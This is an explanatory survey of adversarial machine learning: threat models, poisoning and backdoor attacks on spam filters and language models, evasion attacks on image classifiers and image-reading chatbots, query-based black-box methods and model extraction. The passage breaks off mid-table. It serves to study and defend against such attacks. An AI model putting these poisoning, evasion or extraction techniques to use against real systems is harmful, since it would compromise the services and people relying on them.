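# How easily machine learning systems can be attacked: the knowledge, access and poisoned data an attacker needs

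## The three kinds of attack and how their difficulty is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Programmers build these systems by collecting examples and running an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit them, rather than by writing the rules by hand. This gives attackers openings that ordinary programs do not have. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model handles it wrongly. A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An extraction attack recovers a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries, which are inputs that someone submits to see the model's output.

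What these attacks demand varies enormously. One may need a copy of the whole model, another only an email account.

### Training and use

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 100,000 emails, 50,000 of them spam and 50,000 legitimate. A simple filter can do this by counting words. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe how SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter of the time, went about it. Let s be the fraction of the spam emails in the training data that contain a given word w, and h the fraction of the legitimate emails that contain it. The raw spam score of the word is then

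P(w) = s / (s + h)

When the two classes are equal in size, as in the company's data, this is the share of spam among the emails that contain the word. A word that occurs in 900 spam emails and 100 legitimate ones scores 0.9. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines the scores of the most informative words in a new email into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the email legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

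The word scores are the filter's parameters, the numbers set during training. They stay fixed during deployment, when the company is using the filter, until the next round of training.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same two stages, but their training has more parts. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 20 tokens for each parameter, or 260 billion tokens for their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. In post-training, which follows, the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Post-training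 uses far less data, which is chosen much more carefully. An attacker can tamper with pretraining by putting text on the web, but tampering with post-training probably requires joining the people who write or rate the answers.

### The three attacks against a spam filter

Evasion is the everyday kind of attack. A spammer rewords an advertisement until the filter lets it through. The filter itself has not changed, so it catches other spammers' messages as well as it did before.

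A poisoning attack targets the next version of the filter. If the company retrains every week on the mail it receives, anyone who can send it mail can add to its training data. Nelson and colleagues point out that labelling the mail by hand doesn't prevent this, because staff will correctly label the attacker's emails as spam and the filter will still learn from them. A word that appears in 600 legitimate emails and 200 spam emails scores 0.25. If 1,000 of the 50,000 spam emails come from an attacker who has put that word in every one, the word appears in 1,200 spam emails and its score rises to 0.67. Most words appear in only a small fraction of mail, so a thousand emails can outweigh the genuine counts for many words at once, and the filter begins to mistake ordinary correspondence for spam.

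Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. Nelson and colleagues measured its effect on the spam filter SpamBayes. The most effective practical version of their attack added 101 emails to 10,000 real ones and made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that a user would be better off without it.

In an extraction attack, someone submits many emails to the company's filter, records each verdict, and trains a second filter to give the same verdicts. A competitor might want the copy as a product, while a spammer might use it to test emails without risking a blocked account. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate model, whether the attacker trains it or downloads a similar model.

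All of this has happened to real email systems, at least in trials. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, reports that researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training a surrogate and applying what they learned from it to the real system. It also records that attackers sent millions of emails in large-scale efforts to poison Google's Gmail filter.

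### What a threat model contains

Whether the filter can be attacked depends on who is attacking it. A threat model states the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge, access and budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a security claim without a threat model is hardly scientific. They reason that either no experiment could contradict such a claim or a trivial one does, because an attacker with no limits can always win by rewriting the model itself.

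Security engineers usually sort attackers' goals into three kinds. An attack on availability makes the system useless to everyone, as in the SpamBayes experiment. An attack on integrity leaves the system working but makes it err on inputs the attacker chooses, such as one spammer's messages. An attack on confidentiality obtains something secret, such as the model or facts about its training data.

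*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowledge, which is what the attacker can observe, from access (which it calls capability), which is mainly what the attacker can alter. A former engineer might remember every detail of the company's filter but be unable to change a single training email, while a stranger who knows nothing about the filter can change the training data with just an email account. Vassilev and colleagues list the things an attacker might control: training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs at the time of use. They also include the ability to submit queries, and note that seeing the data or the parameters without changing them can still matter a great deal because it makes stronger attacks possible.

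Budget sets how much of all this the attacker can afford. Grosse and colleagues want cost to be a dimension of its own, on the grounds that people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend. For the company's filter, three plausible threat models might look like this:

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Get one advertisement into inboxes | That the filter scores words | Writing the email and seeing whether it arrives | Test messages sent before the company blocks the sender |
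| Poisoning | Make staff switch the filter off | The language the staff write in | Sending mail that the company later trains on | Emails that reach the training data |
| Extraction | Obtain a working copy | The general type of filter | Submitting emails and reading the verdicts | Queries, and any fee for them |

### How much the attacker knows

A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters, and many definitions add the training data and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Many cases fall between the two. An attacker may know a model's design but not its parameters, or have data similar to the training data but not the training data itself.

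Black-box attackers differ in how much they can learn from each query. If the company's filter returns a score, a spammer who changes one word and sees the score fall from 0.93 to 0.91 knows that the change helped. If it returns only "spam" or "not spam", most changes make no visible difference, and the spammer has to send many more messages to learn as much. Some researchers also describe a "no-box" attacker, who cannot query the model at all.

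Much of the research assumes the white-box case, even though most companies guard their models closely. The reason is Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. It holds that a design should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, where they think it unreasonable to expect a defence to stay secret. They allow a defender some small secrets if the defender can replace them easily and the attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. A model's parameters look like poor secrets by that standard, because replacing them means training again and extraction attacks are designed to recover them.

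White-box testing also has a practical advantage, because a defence that holds against an attacker who sees everything also holds against one who sees less, while the reverse is not true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that white-box testing became the most common kind for this reason, because the strongest attacks measure a defence most accurately.

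The assumption can also make attacks look easier than they are, though. A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider could find or use it. After surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry, Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker". Any figure for the effort an attack took therefore needs to be reported with the knowledge the attacker was given.

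### Backdoors, and two ways of counting poison

Some poisoners plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the company's filter, a backdoor might let through any spam that carries some unusual mark while the filter sorts all other mail correctly. This requires more of the attacker than wrecking the filter does. The obvious way to plant the backdoor is to add marked emails labelled as legitimate to the training data, but the attackers in the SpamBayes experiment could add only emails labelled as spam. The attacker must also put the mark in the spam they send later. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

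Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If 940 of 1,000 spam emails containing the trigger reach the inbox, the rate is 94%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which should be about the same as it would be without the poisoned data. Both measurements are needed, because a broken filter that delivers every email would have a 100% attack success rate without having a backdoor. In some experiments, Souly and colleagues also test inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, to see whether only the trigger itself causes the hidden behaviour.

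Researchers use the terms for poisoning attacks inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some papers use "stealthiness" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, while others use it to mean that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. The meaning of "poisoning" also varies. In some papers the attacker supplies only data, while in others the attacker trains the model and hands it over already corrupted. The second attacker has far more control, so the two sets of results should not be compared directly.

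Another measure of difficulty is how much poison the attacker needs. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and the poison rate is their share of all training data. For a filter trained on 100,000 emails, a poison rate of 1% is a poison count of 1,000. If the attacker's emails are added to 100,000 clean ones, the count is about 1,010, because the poison also enlarges the total. This is also why the figure in the SpamBayes experiment is 101 rather than a round number. At the same 1% rate, a training set of a billion documents would need 10 million poisoned ones.

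The poisoning rate also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. The SpamBayes attack emails were very long. In one version of the attack, they made up 2% of the messages but held about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, so poison was roughly 86% of the training text. For language models, by contrast, an attack can succeed with a tiny share of the tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could backdoor every size of model they tested, and those documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

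### Why no single number ranks the attacks

Researchers measure difficulty in different units depending on the type of attack. For black-box evasion and extraction, they usually report the query budget, which is the number of inputs an attacker can submit to the victim model. For poisoning, they report the number or proportion of poisoned examples.

Attacks can sometimes be compared by how much money they cost. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a price of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each.

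Working hours, computing time and skill also matter, but they are harder to measure. Attacks can take less skill than the research literature suggests. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which, according to US prosecutors, a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

These units can't be converted into one another. Sending a thousand queries may take a script a few minutes, or be impossible if the service blocks an account after fifty. Supplying a thousand poisoned emails is easy if the attacker's mail goes straight into the training data, but impossible if it never gets there. An attacker who has more of one resource may also need less of another. For example, a white-box attacker may know enough about the model to need no queries at all.

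*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attacks' success rates across threat models or goals, because the rates measure different risks. The spam experiments show how such a comparison could mislead. Adding about 1% of attack emails to the training data was enough to ruin SpamBayes for all mail. Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular email. With 100 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000 and an even chance of guessing each word in the target email, they succeeded only 32% of the time. The narrower attack used about twice the share of the training data and usually failed, but the broader one would have been no use to an attacker who wanted to suppress a rival's bid without anyone noticing.

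## How much access an evasion attack needs

An evasion attacker changes only the input they submit, so how much of the victim model they can see matters most. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) divides evasion attacks into four types on that basis. In the first, the attacker has the model's parameters. In the second, they attack a surrogate model and hope the result also fools the victim. In the other two, they query the victim, which returns either a score for each possible answer or only its final decision.

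Most measurements come from image classifiers. An image is a list of brightness values, and an attacker can shift all of them slightly without changing what a person sees. Researchers usually scale the values from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white. The usual test images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer, which is much harder.

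### Attacks with the full parameters

A white-box attacker can treat evasion as an optimisation problem. During training, the developer adjusts the parameters to make the loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the problem as

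maximise ℓ(y, x′, w) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, w the model's parameters and x′ the changed input. The maximum size of the change is ε. Under the most common measure of size, no single feature may change by more than ε. Every feature must also stay within its valid range, such as 0 to 1 for brightness. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want.

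To solve this, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients. The attacker moves every feature a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any that have passed the cap, and repeats. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) includes such an attack as a baseline, which fooled the image classifier Inception v3 on 99.9% of images in 20 steps with changes of at most 0.05.

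A linear model shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose a spam filter has 1,000 features and computes its score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the filter labels an email as spam when the score is above zero. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.05. They lower the features with positive weights and raise those with negative weights, so each change reduces the score by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Over 1,000 features the score falls by 1.0, which would turn a score of 0.6 into −0.4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03.

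Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, changing each feature by at most ε can move the score by ε × m × n. The total grows with n even though the cap on each feature stays the same, and a photograph can easily have 150,000 features. They tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after changes of 0.25 per pixel. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

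The best-known defence, adversarial training, uses the same optimisation problem. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answers to the attacked inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this as one problem nested inside another, in which the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even when an attacker makes it as high as possible. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way, its error rate on attacked inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the attacks used only a single gradient step.

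### Attacks through a surrogate

An attacker without the victim model's parameters can solve the same problem using a surrogate model's parameters, then send the resulting input to the victim. If the input also fools the victim, researchers say it transfers.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models hosted by commercial services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded handwritten digits, and each service trained a classifier on them without revealing its parameters. They then trained surrogate models on the classifiers' answers to a limited number of queries. After 800 queries, the best surrogates produced inputs that fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. The changes were large, at 0.3 per pixel, but people could still read the digits.

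Even an inaccurate surrogate can produce inputs that fool the target model. Papernot and colleagues built one from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. It read only 67% of test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the inputs they made with it fooled MetaMind's model.

Demontis and colleagues worked out when to expect this. If ε caps the overall length of the change, and the change is small, a transferred attack raises the victim's loss by about

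ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the size of the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the victim's gradient and the surrogate's. A white-box attacker uses the victim's own gradient, so θ is zero and cos θ is 1. For anyone else, cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the victim is the linear filter, and a surrogate's weights have the same sign as the victim's for 750 of the 1,000 features. An attack on the surrogate then moves the victim's score by 0.75 in the intended direction and 0.25 in the other, for a net change of 0.5 instead of 1.0. If the signs agreed for only 500 features, the attack would not change the score. Models that learn the same task from similar data usually agree far more often than that, so an attacker can often move the victim's score in the intended direction without having seen the victim.

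The other factors are the size of the victim's gradient and the stability of the surrogate. A victim whose loss changes sharply with small changes to the input is easier to fool with any surrogate. A surrogate is unstable if its loss would be quite different after training on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. An attack developed on an unstable surrogate may exploit a quirk of that one model and fail on the victim, so simpler surrogates often work better than complex ones. Demontis and colleagues confirmed their analysis on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware.

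Early attempts at targeted transfer on photographs usually failed. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack by Liu and colleagues that used several surrogates at once against a commercial classifier from Clarifai. Only 18% of the targeted inputs transferred.

Adversarial training can also block transfer. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of 0.3, only 1.31% of transferred inputs with changes of that size fooled it. Since then, developers have published many defended models that an attacker could download as surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gathered 71 of them for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 21 for ImageNet. The researchers tried the least robust, the median and the most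 robust as surrogates and found that the choice made little difference.

### Attacks that use scores

If a service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the parameters. The simplest way is to nudge one brightness value at a time and watch the score. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, this takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead nudge all the values at once, first in a random direction u and then in the opposite direction. After doing this for n random directions, they estimate the gradient as

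(1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] u

where P is the score of the answer the attacker wants and σ is the size of the nudge. Directions that change the score a lot count for more in the sum. The estimate is rough, but a rough direction is enough for one small step. Ilyas and colleagues spent 50 queries on each estimate, so their median attack of 11,550 queries took about 230 steps.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some labels and published no list of the labels it used. Changes of up to 0.1 to a photograph of skiers made the service label it as a dog.

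*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses the model's scores but not its gradients. It changes a randomly placed square in the image and keeps the change only if the score moves closer to a wrong answer. Squares work well because the classifiers tested process images in small square patches. The attack starts by adding a pattern of stripes, which alone fooled one classifier, VGG-16, on at least half the images, so the median number of queries for that model was one.

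### Attacks that use only the decision

Most small changes to an image leave the model's decision as it was, so the Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues begins with an input that the model already labels differently from the original image. This can be random noise or, for a targeted attack, a real picture of the target class. The attack moves this input towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that preserve the wrong answer. It follows the boundary between the two answers until it gets close to the original. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the image was clearly a cat to a human viewer, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

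The method worked on two Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, without using the scores that Clarifai supplied. Most images needed larger changes than were needed to fool the ImageNet classifiers, and some ended up with slightly visible noise.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a method that uses queries more efficiently. The attacker makes small random changes to an input at the decision boundary and compares the changes that flip the model's decision with those that don't, which shows roughly which way the boundary faces. The attacker can then take one long step in a good direction instead of many short ones in random directions.

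### How far query counts fell

The table compares results on ImageNet. The query counts are medians, except in the last row, where the researchers fixed the budget at 1,000 queries.

| Source | What the attacker sees | Goal and model | Largest change | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Targeted, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
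| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Targeted, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | Targeted, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Targeted, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 100% | 2,859 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Untargeted, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 99.7% | 24 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Untargeted, Inception v3 | 0.016 | 94.6% | 391 |
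| *HopSkipJumpAttack* | Top label only | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 0.063 | About 50% | 1,000 |

For targeted attacks that use the model's scores, the median number of queries fell to a quarter of its earlier value in under two years. The attacker's goal makes a much bigger difference, since an untargeted attack on the same model took 24 queries instead of 2,859. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that changes of 0.05 are visible, and when they limited the untargeted attack to changes too small to see, the median rose from 24 queries to 391.

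Comparing query counts across papers can exaggerate the progress of attacks that use only the model's decision, because the attacks may stop at different points. Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million queries per image for their untargeted Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, compared with 1,000 in the last row, but they ran it until it could shrink the change no further. They say that it needs far fewer queries to reach a change that people can't see. *HopSkipJumpAttack* compares its own method with the Boundary Attack more fairly, on the same model. The Boundary Attack's median change was 0.030 after 20,000 queries, while the newer method's was 0.017 after 5,000.

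In targeted attacks without scores, the newer method's median change to the input was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, nearly twice the usual cap. Providers who withheld scores in 2019 were therefore still making targeted attacks much harder.

The average number of queries can also be much higher than the median. The untargeted attack that took a median of 24 queries took 197 on average, because a few images were much harder than the rest. Hard images matter less to a spammer, who can use whichever of a hundred versions of an advertisement gets through first, than to someone who has to get one particular image past the classifier.

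### When less access works better

Some defences hide the gradient from attackers without making the model more robust, which is called gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues observed it when they trained a classifier to resist input changes of 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. Inputs made from the classifier's own gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time, while inputs transferred from a surrogate model succeeded 38.54% of the time. The black-box attack did better because the surrogate's gradient was still informative.

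Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first, had the same flaw. Brendel and colleagues recount that it cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, until other researchers adjusted the attacks and brought the rate back to nearly 100%. The Boundary Attack needed no adjustment because it doesn't use gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues broke another defence, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. The defended ImageNet model kept 76.1% accuracy under a gradient attack but only 0.4% under their score-based attack.

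The usual argument for white-box testing therefore holds only if the tester has used the best attack available, so a low success rate for one gradient attack isn't enough.

### Commercial systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent attackers often build a starting input on a surrogate, then use queries only to refine it. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that a targeted attack usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the attacker can't see the model's scores. The paper used CLIP, a public model that links images to text, to make the starting input for an existing attack on ResNet-50, with changes of at most 16/255 (about 0.06). This reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half the images needed no more than 12, which an ordinary user might send.

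*DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a similar two-stage attack on the Chinese company Baidu's image recognition service. With a limited number of queries, the attack changed the top three labels for 92% of 50 images. It succeeded on many of them before using up its queries, because the changes from the surrogate had already brought the images close to being misclassified.

Other researchers have worked on attacks that use few queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents a targeted attack for attackers who see only the model's decision and can make fewer than 1,000 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests attacks on CLIP with as few as 50 queries. It reports a success rate 32% higher than the strongest earlier method's, with half the queries. The researchers also attacked commercial services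 from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, but compared their method with only one other there because the calls were so expensive.

Transfer has improved too, and it now works on chatbots that accept images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested transferred images on 10 leading commercial models and reported an average attack success rate of 77.1%, against 65.5% for the best earlier method. On six of the models, the rate rose from 47.7% with changes of up to 8/255 to 67.3% with 12/255 and 81.4% with 16/255. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, used through their ordinary web pages, all describing a picture of a panda as a dog and a picture of a pizza as elephants. These examples were chosen for the paper, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

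The 77.1% isn't directly comparable to the 18% that Liu and colleagues achieved on Clarifai. A classifier picks a label from a list, but a chatbot writes a description, so researchers have to decide how closely the description must match the attacker's target, and a looser standard gives a higher rate. Still, the attacks on chatbots needed neither the victim's parameters nor a long series of queries, and they succeeded against current products more than half the time.

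Language models also have safeguards against harmful requests, and evaluators usually measure the effort of defeating them in hours of expert work rather than in queries. In published evaluations, this has taken from minutes to many hours, depending on the model and how heavily its developer protects the subject of the request.

### Rate limits and query detection

Providers can charge for queries and limit their rate, but this does little to stop an attack that needs few queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper on reconstructing a model's training images, gives the price of commercial face recognition as $0.001 or more per call. At $0.001 per call, the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed without scores would cost $2,700 for one image, and at one query per second they would take a month. The 2,350 queries of the 2025 attack with a surrogate would cost $2.35 and take about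 40 minutes.

Providers can also look for query attacks, which submit hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images. Few ordinary users do this, and *From Head to Tail* considers such bursts easy to detect and cut off. Detectors compare each new query with a record of past ones. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) cites one such detector, Blacklight (2022), and a later paper that concluded that these defences were not yet secure against black-box attacks. Researchers are still proposing new defences, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which is meant to counter attackers who use the model's scores and adapt to the defence.

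An attacker can avoid detection in several ways. Papernot and colleagues point out that a group of users could divide the queries among themselves so that no single account looks unusual. An attacker who needs only 12 queries may not stand out at all. Query detection also does nothing against a pure transfer attack, in which the provider receives a single image. Detection is probably most useful against an attacker who has no good surrogate and needs one particular wrong answer, since that attacker needs the most queries.

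### Inputs that must keep working

Success rates on photographs could make other kinds of evasion look easier than they are. An image is still a valid image after any change to its pixels, but a program with random changes will probably crash. Malware that gets past a detector and then fails to run is useless to the attacker, as is a spam email too garbled for anyone to tell what it advertises.

To account for this in the optimisation problem, Demontis and colleagues replace the cap on the size of the change with a set of permitted changes. For malware, these are the changes that leave the program's harmful functions intact. A search by trial and error can apply the same rule. Ilyas and colleagues describe a 2016 attack by Xu and colleagues that repeatedly altered a malicious PDF, while preserving its malicious behaviour, until a detector accepted it. Later attacks on detectors for Windows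 malware also kept the programs working, and some of the altered files got past commercial antivirus products.

Malware authors can make larger changes than people who attack image classifiers. The cap of 0.05 on changes to an image is a rough stand-in for what a person would notice, but hardly anyone looks at a program's bytes before running it. A malware author can therefore add as much as they like, provided the program still works. Because these limits differ so much, query counts from ImageNet are a poor guide to the effort of evading a malware detector.

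## How many queries it takes to copy a model

The number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model depends largely on how good the copy has to be. An evasion attacker can often manage with a rough surrogate model, but other attackers want a better copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals. The easiest is to match the victim model's accuracy. Matching its answers, including its mistakes, is harder, and researchers call this fidelity. The hardest is to recover the parameters, so that the copy gives the same answer as the victim to every possible input.

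Suppose a company's spam filter sorts 95% of emails correctly. A copy can match that accuracy and still classify 10% of emails differently, if the two filters make their mistakes on different emails. This wouldn't matter to a competitor who wants to sell the copy, but it would matter to a spammer who uses it to test messages, because the original would catch some of the messages that get past the copy.

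### Training a copy on the victim's answers

Attackers usually match a model's accuracy by sending it inputs, recording its answers, and training a new model on them. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on classifiers for two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs.

| Images | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy after 250 queries | Copy's accuracy after 4,000 queries |
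|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.36% | 95.82% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.75% | 87.98% | 93.29% |

The attacker in this experiment had the big advantage of holding all of the victim's training images, though not their labels. The researchers used a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. Copies trained only on the 250 images that the victim had labelled reached just 79.25% and 53.35%. An outsider would rarely have the victim's own images, though similar ones might work nearly as well.

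They also attacked a much larger classifier, with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. They sent it 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet and trained a copy on its outputs. The correct label was among the copy's top five predictions 94.26% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the original. But a model trained on ImageNet's own public labels reached 93.70%, so the 1.3 million queries gained the attacker only about half a percentage point.

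Fidelity is hard to push to 100% this way, because training starts from random parameter values and uses the examples in random order. On a set of clothing images, copies trained on the victim's exact training data agreed with it on only 93.4% of test images. Using the same random choices as the victim raised this to just 93.7%. The limit varies with the task, though. With 4,000 queries, the copy of the house-number classifier agreed with its victim on 97.6% of test images, probably because that victim made fewer mistakes.

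### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker can sometimes work out the parameters with algebra. Their simplest victim was logistic regression, a common model for sorting inputs into two classes. It has a weight for each of its d features and one extra number, the bias b. It first computes

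z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and then turns z into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability of the other class is 1 − p = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)). Dividing p by 1 − p leaves e^z, so

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. An attacker who receives p can calculate the log-odds, and they already know the x values because they chose them. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

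For example, take a spam filter with two features, the number of links in an email and the number of words in capitals. The attacker needs three queries:

| Links | Words in capitals | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2 | b = −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0 | w₁ + b = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2689 | −1 | w₂ + b = −1 |

So b is −2, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1. The attacker can now calculate the filter's score for any email without sending it. For an email with one link and one word in capitals, z is 1 and the score is 0.73. This works only if none of the equations follows from the others. Emails with zero, one and two of both features would not work, because the attacker could work out only the sum of the two weights, not each weight.

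Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic regression models for several public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform, which then charged at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

The attack also worked on Amazon's machine learning service, against models that the researchers had trained in their own accounts. Copying a classifier for handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The equations for neural networks aren't linear, so the researchers searched for an approximate solution. They used 2,225 queries to copy a network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on 98.68% of test inputs. Five times as many queries raised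 this to 99.96%.

Some services return a score and also a counterfactual explanation, which tells a user what would have changed the decision, such as how much more income a loan applicant would have needed. If the model is linear and the service measures ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest change that reverses the decision is perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers, so a single explanation reveals where the boundary is and which way it faces. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries recover the exact parameters, and that the number needed depends on how the service measures distance.

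Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries other attacks need. Tramèr and colleagues considered an attack that reconstructs people's faces from a face recognition model. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in the training data by querying the model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Extracting the model took 41,216 queries, and the researchers could then reconstruct the faces on their own computer.

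### Recovering the parameters of neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a bias, and passes the total to the next layer. In the common ReLU design, it passes zero instead if the total is negative. As an input moves along a straight line, a ReLU network's output therefore follows straight segments, with a kink wherever a neuron's total crosses zero.

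An attacker can use these kinks to work out the weights. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, and a later layer multiplies its output by a. The neuron adds nothing to the network's output when it is off and a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) when it is on. Crossing the kink changes the slope of the output by a × w₁ in the direction of x₁ and by a × w₂ in the direction of x₂. If the attacker measures changes of 6 and 3, w₁ must be twice w₂. The attacker can learn only this ratio, because doubling the incoming weights and the bias and halving a would leave every output the same.

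The attacker also has to work out which side of the kink the neuron is active on, which researchers call finding its sign. After doing this for every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can compute that layer's output and start on the next one.

| Source | Hidden layers | Parameters | What the attacker sees | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 12,500 | Raw scores | 150,000 |
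| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | Raw scores | 1.2 million |

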